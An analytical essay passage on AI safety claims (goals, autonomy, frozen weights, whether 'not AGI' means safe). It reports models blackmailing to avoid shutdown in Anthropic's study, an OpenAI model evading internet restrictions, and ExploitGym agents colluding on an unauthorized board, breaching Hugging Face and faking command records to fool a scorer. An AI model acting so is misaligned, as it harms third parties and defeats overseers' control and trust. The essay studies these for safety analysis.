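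They contrast this with agents that learn from a numerical reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, so it learned to flip the red block over. A user could tell a language agent to "put the red block on the blue one", and the model would already be able to interpret the instruction.

To show how much this might matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take four probabilities that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave for the steps to a catastrophe in which people lose control of AGI. Their product, 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, is about 10%, assuming that someone builds AGI. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide two of the probabilities by ten and halve another, which lowers the product to about 0.05%. A milder version of their argument gives 1.9%. Both lower estimates depend on the goal in the file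 being the one that determines what the agent does.

They consider the possibility that the underlying model has goals of its own and hides them in its plans. They think this would be difficult because nobody tells the model that its answers are driving an agent, and because its weights are frozen, so it would have to store any long scheme in the agent's readable memory. The first reason is less convincing now that developers train models to work as agents and tell them which tools they have. The second is stronger, but it protects people only if someone reads the memory files and understands them.

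### Does the written goal drive behaviour?

Researchers can sometimes discover what goal a system has learned by separating things that usually went together in training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to open chests with keys. There were many chests and few keys, so it always made sense to pick up a key. When the researchers moved the agent to a setting with many keys and few chests, it turned out to have the goal of collecting keys for their own sake, as well as opening chests.

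This agent had no written goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a language agent would avoid the mistake because its model understands what keys are for. They may be right about keys, but developers now train language models with rewards too, and a model may learn habits from that training that aren't written in the agent's file.

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" tested 16 models in simulated companies. In the main version of its blackmail scenario, an email assistant had a written goal of serving American interests, which conflicted with the plans of the executive who was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in 96% of runs. The goal can explain this, since a system that has been shut down can't serve American interests. It explains less well why many models also resorted to blackmail when the company's plans didn't conflict with their goal and they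 faced only the threat of replacement. The scenario was artificial and left the assistant few other options, so the rates don't predict how often this would happen in a real office. Still, an ordinary goal assigned by someone else led to a harmful action within a single session.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder example from a real task. During an internal test, OpenAI told a model designed to work alone for very long periods to post its results only to the company's Slack. But the instructions for the public contest it was working on asked entrants to submit results to a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions, and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at that point.

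The model had put the wrong instruction first and kept going, but it hadn't invented a goal, because people had written both instructions. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, so a written goal can stay the same while having less and less effect on the agent. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and restored limited access after further training and better monitoring.

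### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent's only task was to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later studied the agents' messages and transcripts at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

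In the attack, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and accessed credentials and some internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

The agents' motive seems to have been fairly petty. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. The agents soon found a way to produce correct flags without using the specified flaw, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They hoped to learn from Hugging Face's data how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, though, OpenAI wasn't checking transcripts at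 all, and an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag it already had.

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
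| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

They did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and an agent's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted. OpenAI also puts more weight on stealing answers as a motive. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's early statement that the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and OpenAI's August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. This disagreement matters little for long-term goals, since either motive concerns passing a test that would be over within days.

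The written goal clearly didn't determine what the agents did. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and they discussed this restriction at length while looking for ways around it. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

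A short-term goal therefore motivated serious harm, but only in combination with other conditions. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's description of the main model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". OpenAI found that some of its training had rewarded models for going outside the intended limits, and that this behaviour became more common as training continued. It calls the incident an outlier that combined impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. The agents also ran with reduced safeguards. In later tests, the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

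Some of the agents' behaviour went beyond passing their own test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, in her personal view, their willingness to help one another was among the biggest surprises. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something. An agent with little time left passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget, and projects continued after the agents that started them had stopped. OpenAI could truthfully have said that each agent's goal ended with its run, but the agents kept the shared project going through the message board.

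The incident gives Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini some support, because investigators could learn a good deal about the agents' motives from what they wrote. But the investigation came weeks later and took six days, with roughly $400,000 worth of computing and AI assistants that sometimes made mistakes. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records of commands, which agents had inserted as small tests of a way to fool the scorer.

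### What a limit to short tasks prevents

Limiting a system to short tasks can remove some dangers. A system that keeps nothing between sessions can't follow a plan to behave well for six months, win wider access and then misuse it. It also can't slowly collect logins or money for later use. The Scientist AI proposal rules out persistent goals partly for such reasons. OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked on an ExploitGym task, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and end up on the message board, so a strict time limit would probably have kept many agents out of the attack.

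The limit has to cover everything the system can write to, including storage that nobody intended as memory. Even a complete reset may not be enough if the tendency comes from training. Agents were using a message board in June, and OpenAI erased it on 6 July. By the evening of 8 July, new agents with no memory of the old board had started communicating again. Erasing the messages removed the earlier agents' plans, but the new agents had the same kind of training and many of the same impossible tasks.

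Limiting a system to short tasks also does little to prevent misuse by people who have long-term goals of their own. *Role Architectures* points out that proposing a long-term plan can itself be a short task. An assistant that forgets every conversation could still tell an employee, in one answer, how to embezzle for a year without getting caught, and the employee would only have to save the answer.

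## Autonomy as a criterion

A developer who says that an assistant isn't autonomous may mean that it can't get far without help, or that it isn't allowed to act without asking. A tester can measure how far it gets by giving it longer and harder jobs. The developer and the customer decide what it may do without asking, and they can quickly change that decision. A system's permission often doesn't match its ability. A very capable assistant may need a manager's approval to send an email, while a thermostat controls a building's heating for years without needing approval for each change.

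Some researchers use "autonomy" in a third sense, to mean that a system's goals come from the system itself. In *Bridging the Gap*, Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025) want a system to start its own inquiries, out of something like curiosity, and say that today's AI acts only when instructed. A system without this kind of autonomy can still cause plenty of trouble while pursuing an assigned goal. Nor do they offer the lack of initiative as a reason to trust current systems. They list it alongside a lack of self-monitoring, which they think makes systems less safe because someone else has to catch their errors.

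### Inside the definition or beside it

OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of its definition of AGI, so a system that outperformed people at every office job but needed constant direction wouldn't qualify. METR's working definition doesn't mention autonomy but still requires it, since an AGI must automate "complex, months-long projects" at an expert level. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets minimum autonomy scores for levels on the way to "Full AGI". These scores mean little without knowing the tasks, because the lowest level, fixed automation, needs at least 0.95 on scripted workflows, while the next level, for agents built on language models, needs only 0.5 on bounded tasks.

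Morris and colleagues at DeepMind put autonomy on a separate six-level scale, which describes how people and the system divide the work.

| Level | Who does what | Example | Ability at which it is likely to work | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | People do everything | Sketching with a pencil | None | Those that exist already |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Grammar checker | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills |
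| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when a person asks | Summarising a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust; targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | People and the AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Chess training with a program that analyses the games | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Attachment to the AI; rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and people guide it or do subtasks | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
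| 5: Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | Personal assistant that runs by itself | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment; concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues say that greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but doesn't determine which level people choose. Under their definition, a system that isn't autonomous can still be AGI. A company could, for example, build an Expert AGI and use it only as a tool.

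The fourth column gives predictions of when each arrangement will work well, but people may try one long before then. Developers were already giving agents a good deal of autonomy in 2025, although nobody had graded a general system anywhere near Exceptional. Morris and colleagues assume that a level 5 agent can judge when to consult a person. An agent with level 5 freedom but without that judgment could do more damage than a more capable one that has to ask.

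Scales like this one are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. ARC uses the five levels from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) in its own risk ratings and requires stricter controls at higher levels. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user, and name each level after the user's role. Their running example is a user who asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

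| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They edit a plan together and split the work. The user can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which topics to explore further. The user can comment or pause it but can't take over. |
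| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the data and the format. It stops only when it is stuck, for example at a login page, or needs a consequential action approved. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its activity log and switch it off. |

(The labels are easy to mix up. A "consultant" in DeepMind's scale is an AI that waits for someone to call on it, but in this one it is a person whom a fairly independent agent asks for advice.)

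All five rows have the same model, tools and computer. The level 1 agent could have done everything the level 5 agent does, but its developer chose not to let it. So if a company says its assistant isn't autonomous because of a level like this, it is describing what the assistant is allowed to do, and readers can't infer the assistant's abilities from that.

Feng and colleagues also propose a test for an agent's level. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent reaches a set success rate. An agent that can't finish a job alone and one that isn't allowed to could end up at the same level, because both would need a person's help. A customer would want to know which kind they have, since only the restricted agent could suddenly do much more after a change in its settings.

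### One model, five steps

Suppose the company's office assistant starts as a bare model that answers questions. Its weights stay the same, but the people around it make the following changes.

| Step | Who makes the change | What the system can do | What it may do unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model answers a planner's questions about delivery routes | The developer, by releasing it | Give advice | Nothing |
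| 2. A scaffold connects it to maps and the order database | The customer's programmer | Plan routes from today's orders | Look things up |
| 3. The scaffold adds commands for changing routes and emailing drivers, and a manager must approve each use | The customer's programmer | Carry out its plans | Look things up |
| 4. It gets a week-long task, to keep all deliveries on time | The delivery manager | The same | Look things up and decide what to propose next |
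| 5. The approval step goes | The delivery manager | The same | Change routes and email drivers |

Suppose also that the system does most other paid work better than people do, so that it lacks only the autonomy in the charter's definition of AGI. When, if ever, it counts as AGI depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably give it the same score at every step, since they don't credit a model with abilities that a scaffold supplies. DeepMind's grade might rise at step 2 or 3, because the tools improve the system's performance, but it wouldn't change at step 5. Under the charter, the system could become AGI at step 4 if "highly autonomous" means able to work alone for a long time, or at step 5 if it means free to do so.

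On the permission reading, a delivery manager turned a commercial product into AGI by clearing a checkbox. Clearing it did change what could go wrong that week, although it seems odd to say that it changed what kind of system the model was. The developer did nothing after step 1, and its statement that the product was not AGI may have been true when the developer made it.

Feng and colleagues propose a sensible remedy for this. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. If the customer added a tool, the certificate would lapse until someone reviewed it. A claim that a system is not AGI normally has no such conditions, and a customer could still be relying on it at step 5.

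### How long a task can a model complete?

The best-known measure of autonomy as ability is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model would have a 50% chance of completing.

To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then puts the model in a scaffold with tools and runs it six times on each task. Finally, it fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length. One way to write such a curve is

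p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model completes 98% of five-minute tasks, 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of four-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% at two hours, and that is the model's horizon.

A model's time horizon measures how hard a task it can manage. METR tries to correct the misreading that a model with a two-hour horizon can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent with a short horizon can still be left running all week. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

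GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Three years later, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is at least eight doublings, or an average of at least one every four and a half months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the original paper, reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that the pace may have increased in 2024.

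METR warned in May 2026 that horizon values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A model's horizon is hard to estimate if the model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, because there are too few failures to show where its ability runs out. On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

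The models did much worse when success was a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real jobs, because tasks a computer can mark tend to be tidier than ordinary work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing much shorter horizons. He also finds that, at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's horizon on its own work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

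How autonomous a model seems depends heavily on the required success rate. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate but only about an hour at 80%. (METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, which lowered recent values somewhat.) A company that needs four jobs in five done properly might describe the model as barely autonomous. Someone trying to break into a bank's computers can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so even the 50% figure may understate what the model can do for them.

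A model also doesn't have to work alone to have large effects. METR spent August to October 2026 reviewing internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Yet METR heard at Anthropic that research advanced mainly with AI's help, and much less through work AI did entirely by itself. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR thought most useful.

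### Permission and behaviour

Telling an agent what it may do doesn't guarantee that it will comply. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). That rate may not carry over to ordinary office work.

How a developer sets the limit matters. Telling a model in its instructions to stay within its permission doesn't prevent it from doing more, and didn't stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A scaffold that holds every email until a manager clicks "approve" is a real obstacle, at least if the agent has no other way to send one. A developer who offers limited permission as a reason for trust should show what happens when an agent tries to exceed it, because a copy of the instructions is weak evidence.

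### Keeping people in control

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Margaret Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should stop short of full autonomy. All four authors worked at Hugging Face when they wrote it, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into the company.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" ranks systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest of five levels, the program only displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

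Mitchell and colleagues argue that a model's mistakes can do more harm with each increase in autonomy. If the model only displays text, a person can read a false statement and decide what to do. In a system that picks its own tools, the false statement may lead to the wrong tool, and in one that works through many steps, later steps build on the error. At the highest level of autonomy, no fixed list of functions limits what the system can do as a result. Outsiders can also exploit this autonomy. Someone might hide an instruction in a web page that makes an agent send out confidential files, then use those files to find the next victim. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the risks to people grow as users give up control, and they recommend semi-autonomous systems.

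The paper bases this conclusion on a review of products and earlier research, and doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. The conclusion is broadly plausible, and the paper acknowledges that agents also become more helpful as they need less guidance. But writing and running code is an awkward criterion for full autonomy, since ordinary programming assistants do it while a programmer watches. Elsewhere the paper describes full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which is better because it excludes agents that can only run code in a sealed environment.

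The main difficulty with relying on human control is that approval loses its value when reviewers can't keep up. Suppose a manager has eight hours to review an assistant's actions. With 80 actions, she has six minutes for each, but with 2,000 she has about 14 seconds. Suppose also that one action in 200 is harmful, and that she catches nine in ten of these when she reads carefully but only one in ten at a glance. On the busy day, she will approve nine of the ten harmful actions, even though the company can truthfully say that a person approved everything the assistant did.

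Longer time horizons make this worse even if the number of approvals stays the same. If an agent hands over work that would take a reviewer 40 hours to do herself, and she can check it ten times faster than that, the review still takes four hours.

An agent at Feng's level 4 asks only about consequential actions, which saves the manager a lot of reading, but the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", and about a misaligned agent that gradually persuades an inattentive user to approve risky steps. Developers can have another AI system do the first round of checking, but someone then has to make sure the checker works. Limits that don't depend on anyone's attention are more reliable. For example, an assistant with no access to the payment system can't pay a false invoice, even if the manager is too tired to notice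 it.

Approval also protects people only from actions that the approver would object to. Feng and colleagues give the example of two agents tested on whether they can earn money on their own. One succeeds, while the other fails because it needs a user's consent at one point. A safety test might rate the second agent less dangerous, but a user can give that consent with a click. Similarly, requiring an assistant to ask before each step of a break-in at a bank offers no protection if the person it asks wants the money.

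## Changing its own weights as a criterion

A developer who says an assistant can't change its own weights is usually right about the product as sold. The statement could reassure customers because it means they are using the same model the developer tested. It could also address an older fear that a system able to rewrite itself would keep getting more capable until nobody could control it.

### Why fixed weights seem reassuring

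*In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists the evidence that accumulates about a released model, including benchmark results, a report from people who tried to make it misbehave, tests with other software, and increasingly an outside body's approval. All of this evidence applies to one exact set of weights. If the model then learns from its users, the evidence describes a model that is no longer in use. The paper calls this "loss of certification" and considers it a more serious obstacle to learning in use than the computing power required. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at the company, similarly says that static weights help people trust a model, because "if it worked yesterday, it should work today". He adds that a model that kept learning might behave differently for different users.

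Fearing runaway improvement, Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) to hold an AGI to roughly human level by restricting its memory and computing power. These limits wouldn't work if the AGI could rewrite its code or buy more computing power online. They suggest building in a rule against rewriting the code, or encrypting it to make changes harder. The system might still talk a person into changing it, but they think a machine of at most human intelligence wouldn't be persuasive enough. That seems optimistic, given how often ordinary people talk others into things. Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that preventing self-improvement might be very difficult.

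A system that modifies itself may still improve only up to a limit. If the first round of self-training adds 10 points to its score and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 20 points. If each round adds at least as much as the one before, the total gain has no limit. Freezing the weights rules out both cases, but only the second is the runaway improvement that people fear.

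### Which definitions require learning

Trazzi and Yampolskiy call their restricted system an AGI, so they don't think AGI has to be able to improve itself. Most of the main definitions don't require this either. OpenAI's charter and the definition in *Nature* don't mention learning, although many jobs require some. Morris and colleagues expect a general system to learn new skills, and Burnell and colleagues make learning one of their ten faculties, but neither group requires the weights to change. Chollet's definition is entirely about learning, yet GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC games with frozen weights.

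Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to requiring that a system change its own weights, because they give no credit for long-term memory that a scaffold supplies, but a built-in memory separate from the weights might meet their requirement.

Some researchers treat frozen weights as a defect. Amiri Golilarz and colleagues include them among seven gaps between current AI and what they call cognitive autonomy, and also complain that a deployed model can't change how it learns. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* describes a 2026 paper in which Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik similarly complain that engineers have to collect new data and retrain a model whenever conditions change. A developer who advertises frozen weights as a safety feature may therefore have competitors working to eliminate them.

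### How behaviour changes around a fixed model

An assistant's reply depends on its weights, its scaffold and tools, its stored memory, and the current request. Freezing the weights leaves the other three open to change. An employee can change the request by pasting in a manual, and a customer can change the scaffold by connecting the assistant to the payment system or rewriting the scaffold's code. The assistant can change its memory by saving a note.

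Suppose the office assistant pays invoices and keeps notes, which the scaffold adds to its input each morning.

| Day | What happens | What the notes say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | A paper supplier emails new bank details. The assistant holds the payment and asks the manager, who phones the supplier and approves it. | Paper supplier's new details are genuine. |
| Tuesday | Two more suppliers change banks. The manager phones both and approves the payments. | Three changes so far, all genuine. |
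| Wednesday | The manager is busy and tells the assistant not to ask about suppliers the company has used for years. | No need to ask about long-standing suppliers. |
| Thursday | The notes are getting long, so the assistant shortens them. | Changes of bank details are genuine. No need to ask. |
| Friday | A fraudster poses as a recent supplier and sends new bank details. The assistant pays 18,000 euros. | Payment made. |

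A system's behavior can change while its weights stay the same. In an invented case, a manager reasonably tells an assistant that it can pay long-standing suppliers without asking. When the assistant later shortens its notes, it drops the condition about long-standing suppliers, and by Friday it pays a fraudster who emails a request. On Monday, with the same weights, it would have held the payment and asked. The example doesn't show how often such changes happen.

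Yang ranks the parts of an agent by how risky it typically is to let them change. Memory is low to moderate risk, scripts and other skills are moderate, and prompts and planning rules are moderate to high. Weights are high risk, and the process that generates the improvements is higher still. The ranking is plausible because people can read a note in memory and delete it, while a change to the weights may affect every task in ways nobody can read. But it describes typical cases, and a single bad note can cost a lot of money if the agent has access to a company's account.

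Yang proposes keeping some things out of the agent's reach, including its permissions, the tests that judge its changes, the audit log and the means of shutting it down. In the example, the payment software could block any payment to a new account until a person approved it. That would have stopped Friday's payment whatever was in the notes.

Memory and prompts can't replace every kind of learning, so frozen weights limit a system somewhat. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared ways of adapting language models to changing tasks and facts. Prompt-based methods adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Compressing the context made the models more efficient but not much better at learning new tasks.

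### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself without changing its weights. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test, because proving that a change would improve a real AI system is practically impossible.

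The experiment started with a simple programming agent built around a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the software picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent studied records of its test performance, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempted 10 programming tasks and, if it could still edit code, 50 more. The most promising agents went on to 200 tasks. Weak agents stayed in the archive as long as they could still edit code, since a poor version might lead to a good one.

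After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and a way to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best result. When Zhang and colleagues tested the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one. Much of the improvement was therefore in the code around the model, and it carried over to a model that had not helped write that code.

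A developer could truthfully have said that the weights were frozen throughout, even though the system's success rate more than doubled. The system still couldn't change the procedure for choosing agents and keeping the archive, and one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits and found no sign of harmful behaviour. They warn that selecting agents only for benchmark scores could introduce security flaws or make misaligned behaviour worse over successive generations.

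Later systems have loosened some of these limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a task. Testing that agent before release would cover only the tools it started with.

### Models that update their own weights

Some systems do change their weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it. For example, if the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, the model might write that construction began in about 1924. The software trains a small set of added weights on the passage and these statements, then tests the updated model with questions about the passage, without showing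 it the text.

The model also learned to write better material. For each of 50 passages, it wrote five sets of statements. The researchers then trained it to write more like the set that had helped most. They did this twice with Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model. The table gives the share of questions the model then answered correctly, after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
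|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's statements, before it learned to write better ones | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's statements | 47.0% | 43.8% |

On single passages, SEAL beats the much larger GPT-4.1 by a small margin and training on the passage alone by a large one. In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on ARC puzzles and succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had learned to make these choices. The test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right training.

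People still controlled most of the process. They supplied the passages, the questions and the method for updating the weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a system could in principle write any code to modify itself, including its scaffold, but that both studies let the model produce only training data and settings. Testing one set of statements took 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 250 would take two to three hours if run one at a time. Extra rounds also brought diminishing returns. SEAL can change its own weights and is still nowhere near AGI, so this ability is not sufficient for AGI, nor is it necessary.

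SEAL's main weakness was forgetting. As it learned more passages, it gradually got worse at questions about earlier ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a neural network spreads what it knows across the same weights, so changing them for a new fact can damage old ones. The human brain stores new memories quickly in a separate area, the hippocampus, while the neocortex changes more slowly.

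*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) made some progress on this by using one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher gets a worked demonstration in its prompt. The student writes its own answers, and training moves the student towards what the teacher would have written. This method taught new tasks better than ordinary training on demonstrations and caused much less forgetting. One model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

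A model may also be able to recite a new fact without being able to use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models from the Qwen3 family twenty facts in sequence, and found that varied examples prepared them for unfamiliar questions better than repetition did. Twenty facts is far fewer than an office worker picks up in a month. Still, Transformer quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected it to take more than a few years.

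*In-Cell Learning* proposes a way for a model to keep updating its weights without changing the file its developer released. One step in its argument is still open. If the method works, an auditor who checks only the file will find it unchanged, even though the running model has learned something since it was tested.

### Models that help build their successors

A model can also contribute to AI progress by helping to make the next model. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, it said that as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both measures are self-reported, and the second is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

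Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. This is compatible with the 80% figure, because writing code is only part of research. If coding took 30% of a team's time and AI made it ten times faster, the whole job would take 73% as long, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. METR's rough estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic covered only well-defined tasks, so it doesn't clearly conflict with the company's finding.

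Claude can help build a better model without changing its own weights. It writes code and runs experiments, and the results go into the weights of a different model. Anthropic can test that model before releasing it, which is an advantage over a system that changes while customers are using it. But freezing each model's weights doesn't limit how much better the next model can be.

Drexler argued in 2019 that AI systems can gain new capabilities without modifying themselves. He says that developing a capability means building a system that has it, and the builder doesn't have to change. For example, a programmer can write a strong chess program without getting better at chess. Drexler also thinks that central development usually works better than having each system learn alone. A thousand self-driving cars can gather experience a thousand times as fast as one car, and their maker can use all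 of it to train a new version, test it and send it to every car.

This supports developers who want to keep weights frozen, since their customers can still get steady improvements through updates. It also makes frozen weights a weaker reason to trust a system, because Drexler expects automated research to increase AI progress per hour of human work "without obvious bound". He sees "no bright line" between safe AI services and unsafe AGI agents.

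A system can also be dangerous without changing its own weights. A program that is already good at breaking into banks doesn't have to learn anything after its release, and its owner can replace it when a better version comes out. A capable office assistant with frozen weights might not be able to break into a bank, but it could help a criminal write the code to train a second model that can.

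## From "not AGI" to "safe"

A company that calls its office assistant safe because it isn't AGI rarely spells out the reasoning. Written as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Only AGI is dangerous.
2. Every AGI has a certain property, such as self-awareness or long-term goals.
3. The assistant lacks that property, so it isn't AGI.
4. Therefore the assistant is safe.

The conclusion follows from these premises. But people who argue this way tend to start from a weaker premise, such as "AGI is dangerous", and then it doesn't follow. Sharks are dangerous, but a swimmer who learns that the shape beside her isn't a shark may still be next to a jellyfish. The company needs the premise that only AGI is dangerous, which is much harder to defend.

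### Where the argument fails

Some serious harms require very little of what people associate with AGI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a terrorist who asks a chat assistant for detailed instructions for making a biological weapon. The assistant could provide them without goals, memory or permission to act, and its developer could truthfully say that it was not AGI under most definitions. Similarly, OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face whether or not they counted as AGI.

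Someone who infers "safe" from "not AGI" could instead rely on something like the premise that Bengio and colleagues use for the Scientist AI, that only a system with goals and some way to act could escape human control. That premise is more plausible, but it doesn't address other dangers, such as criminals using a good assistant against a bank.

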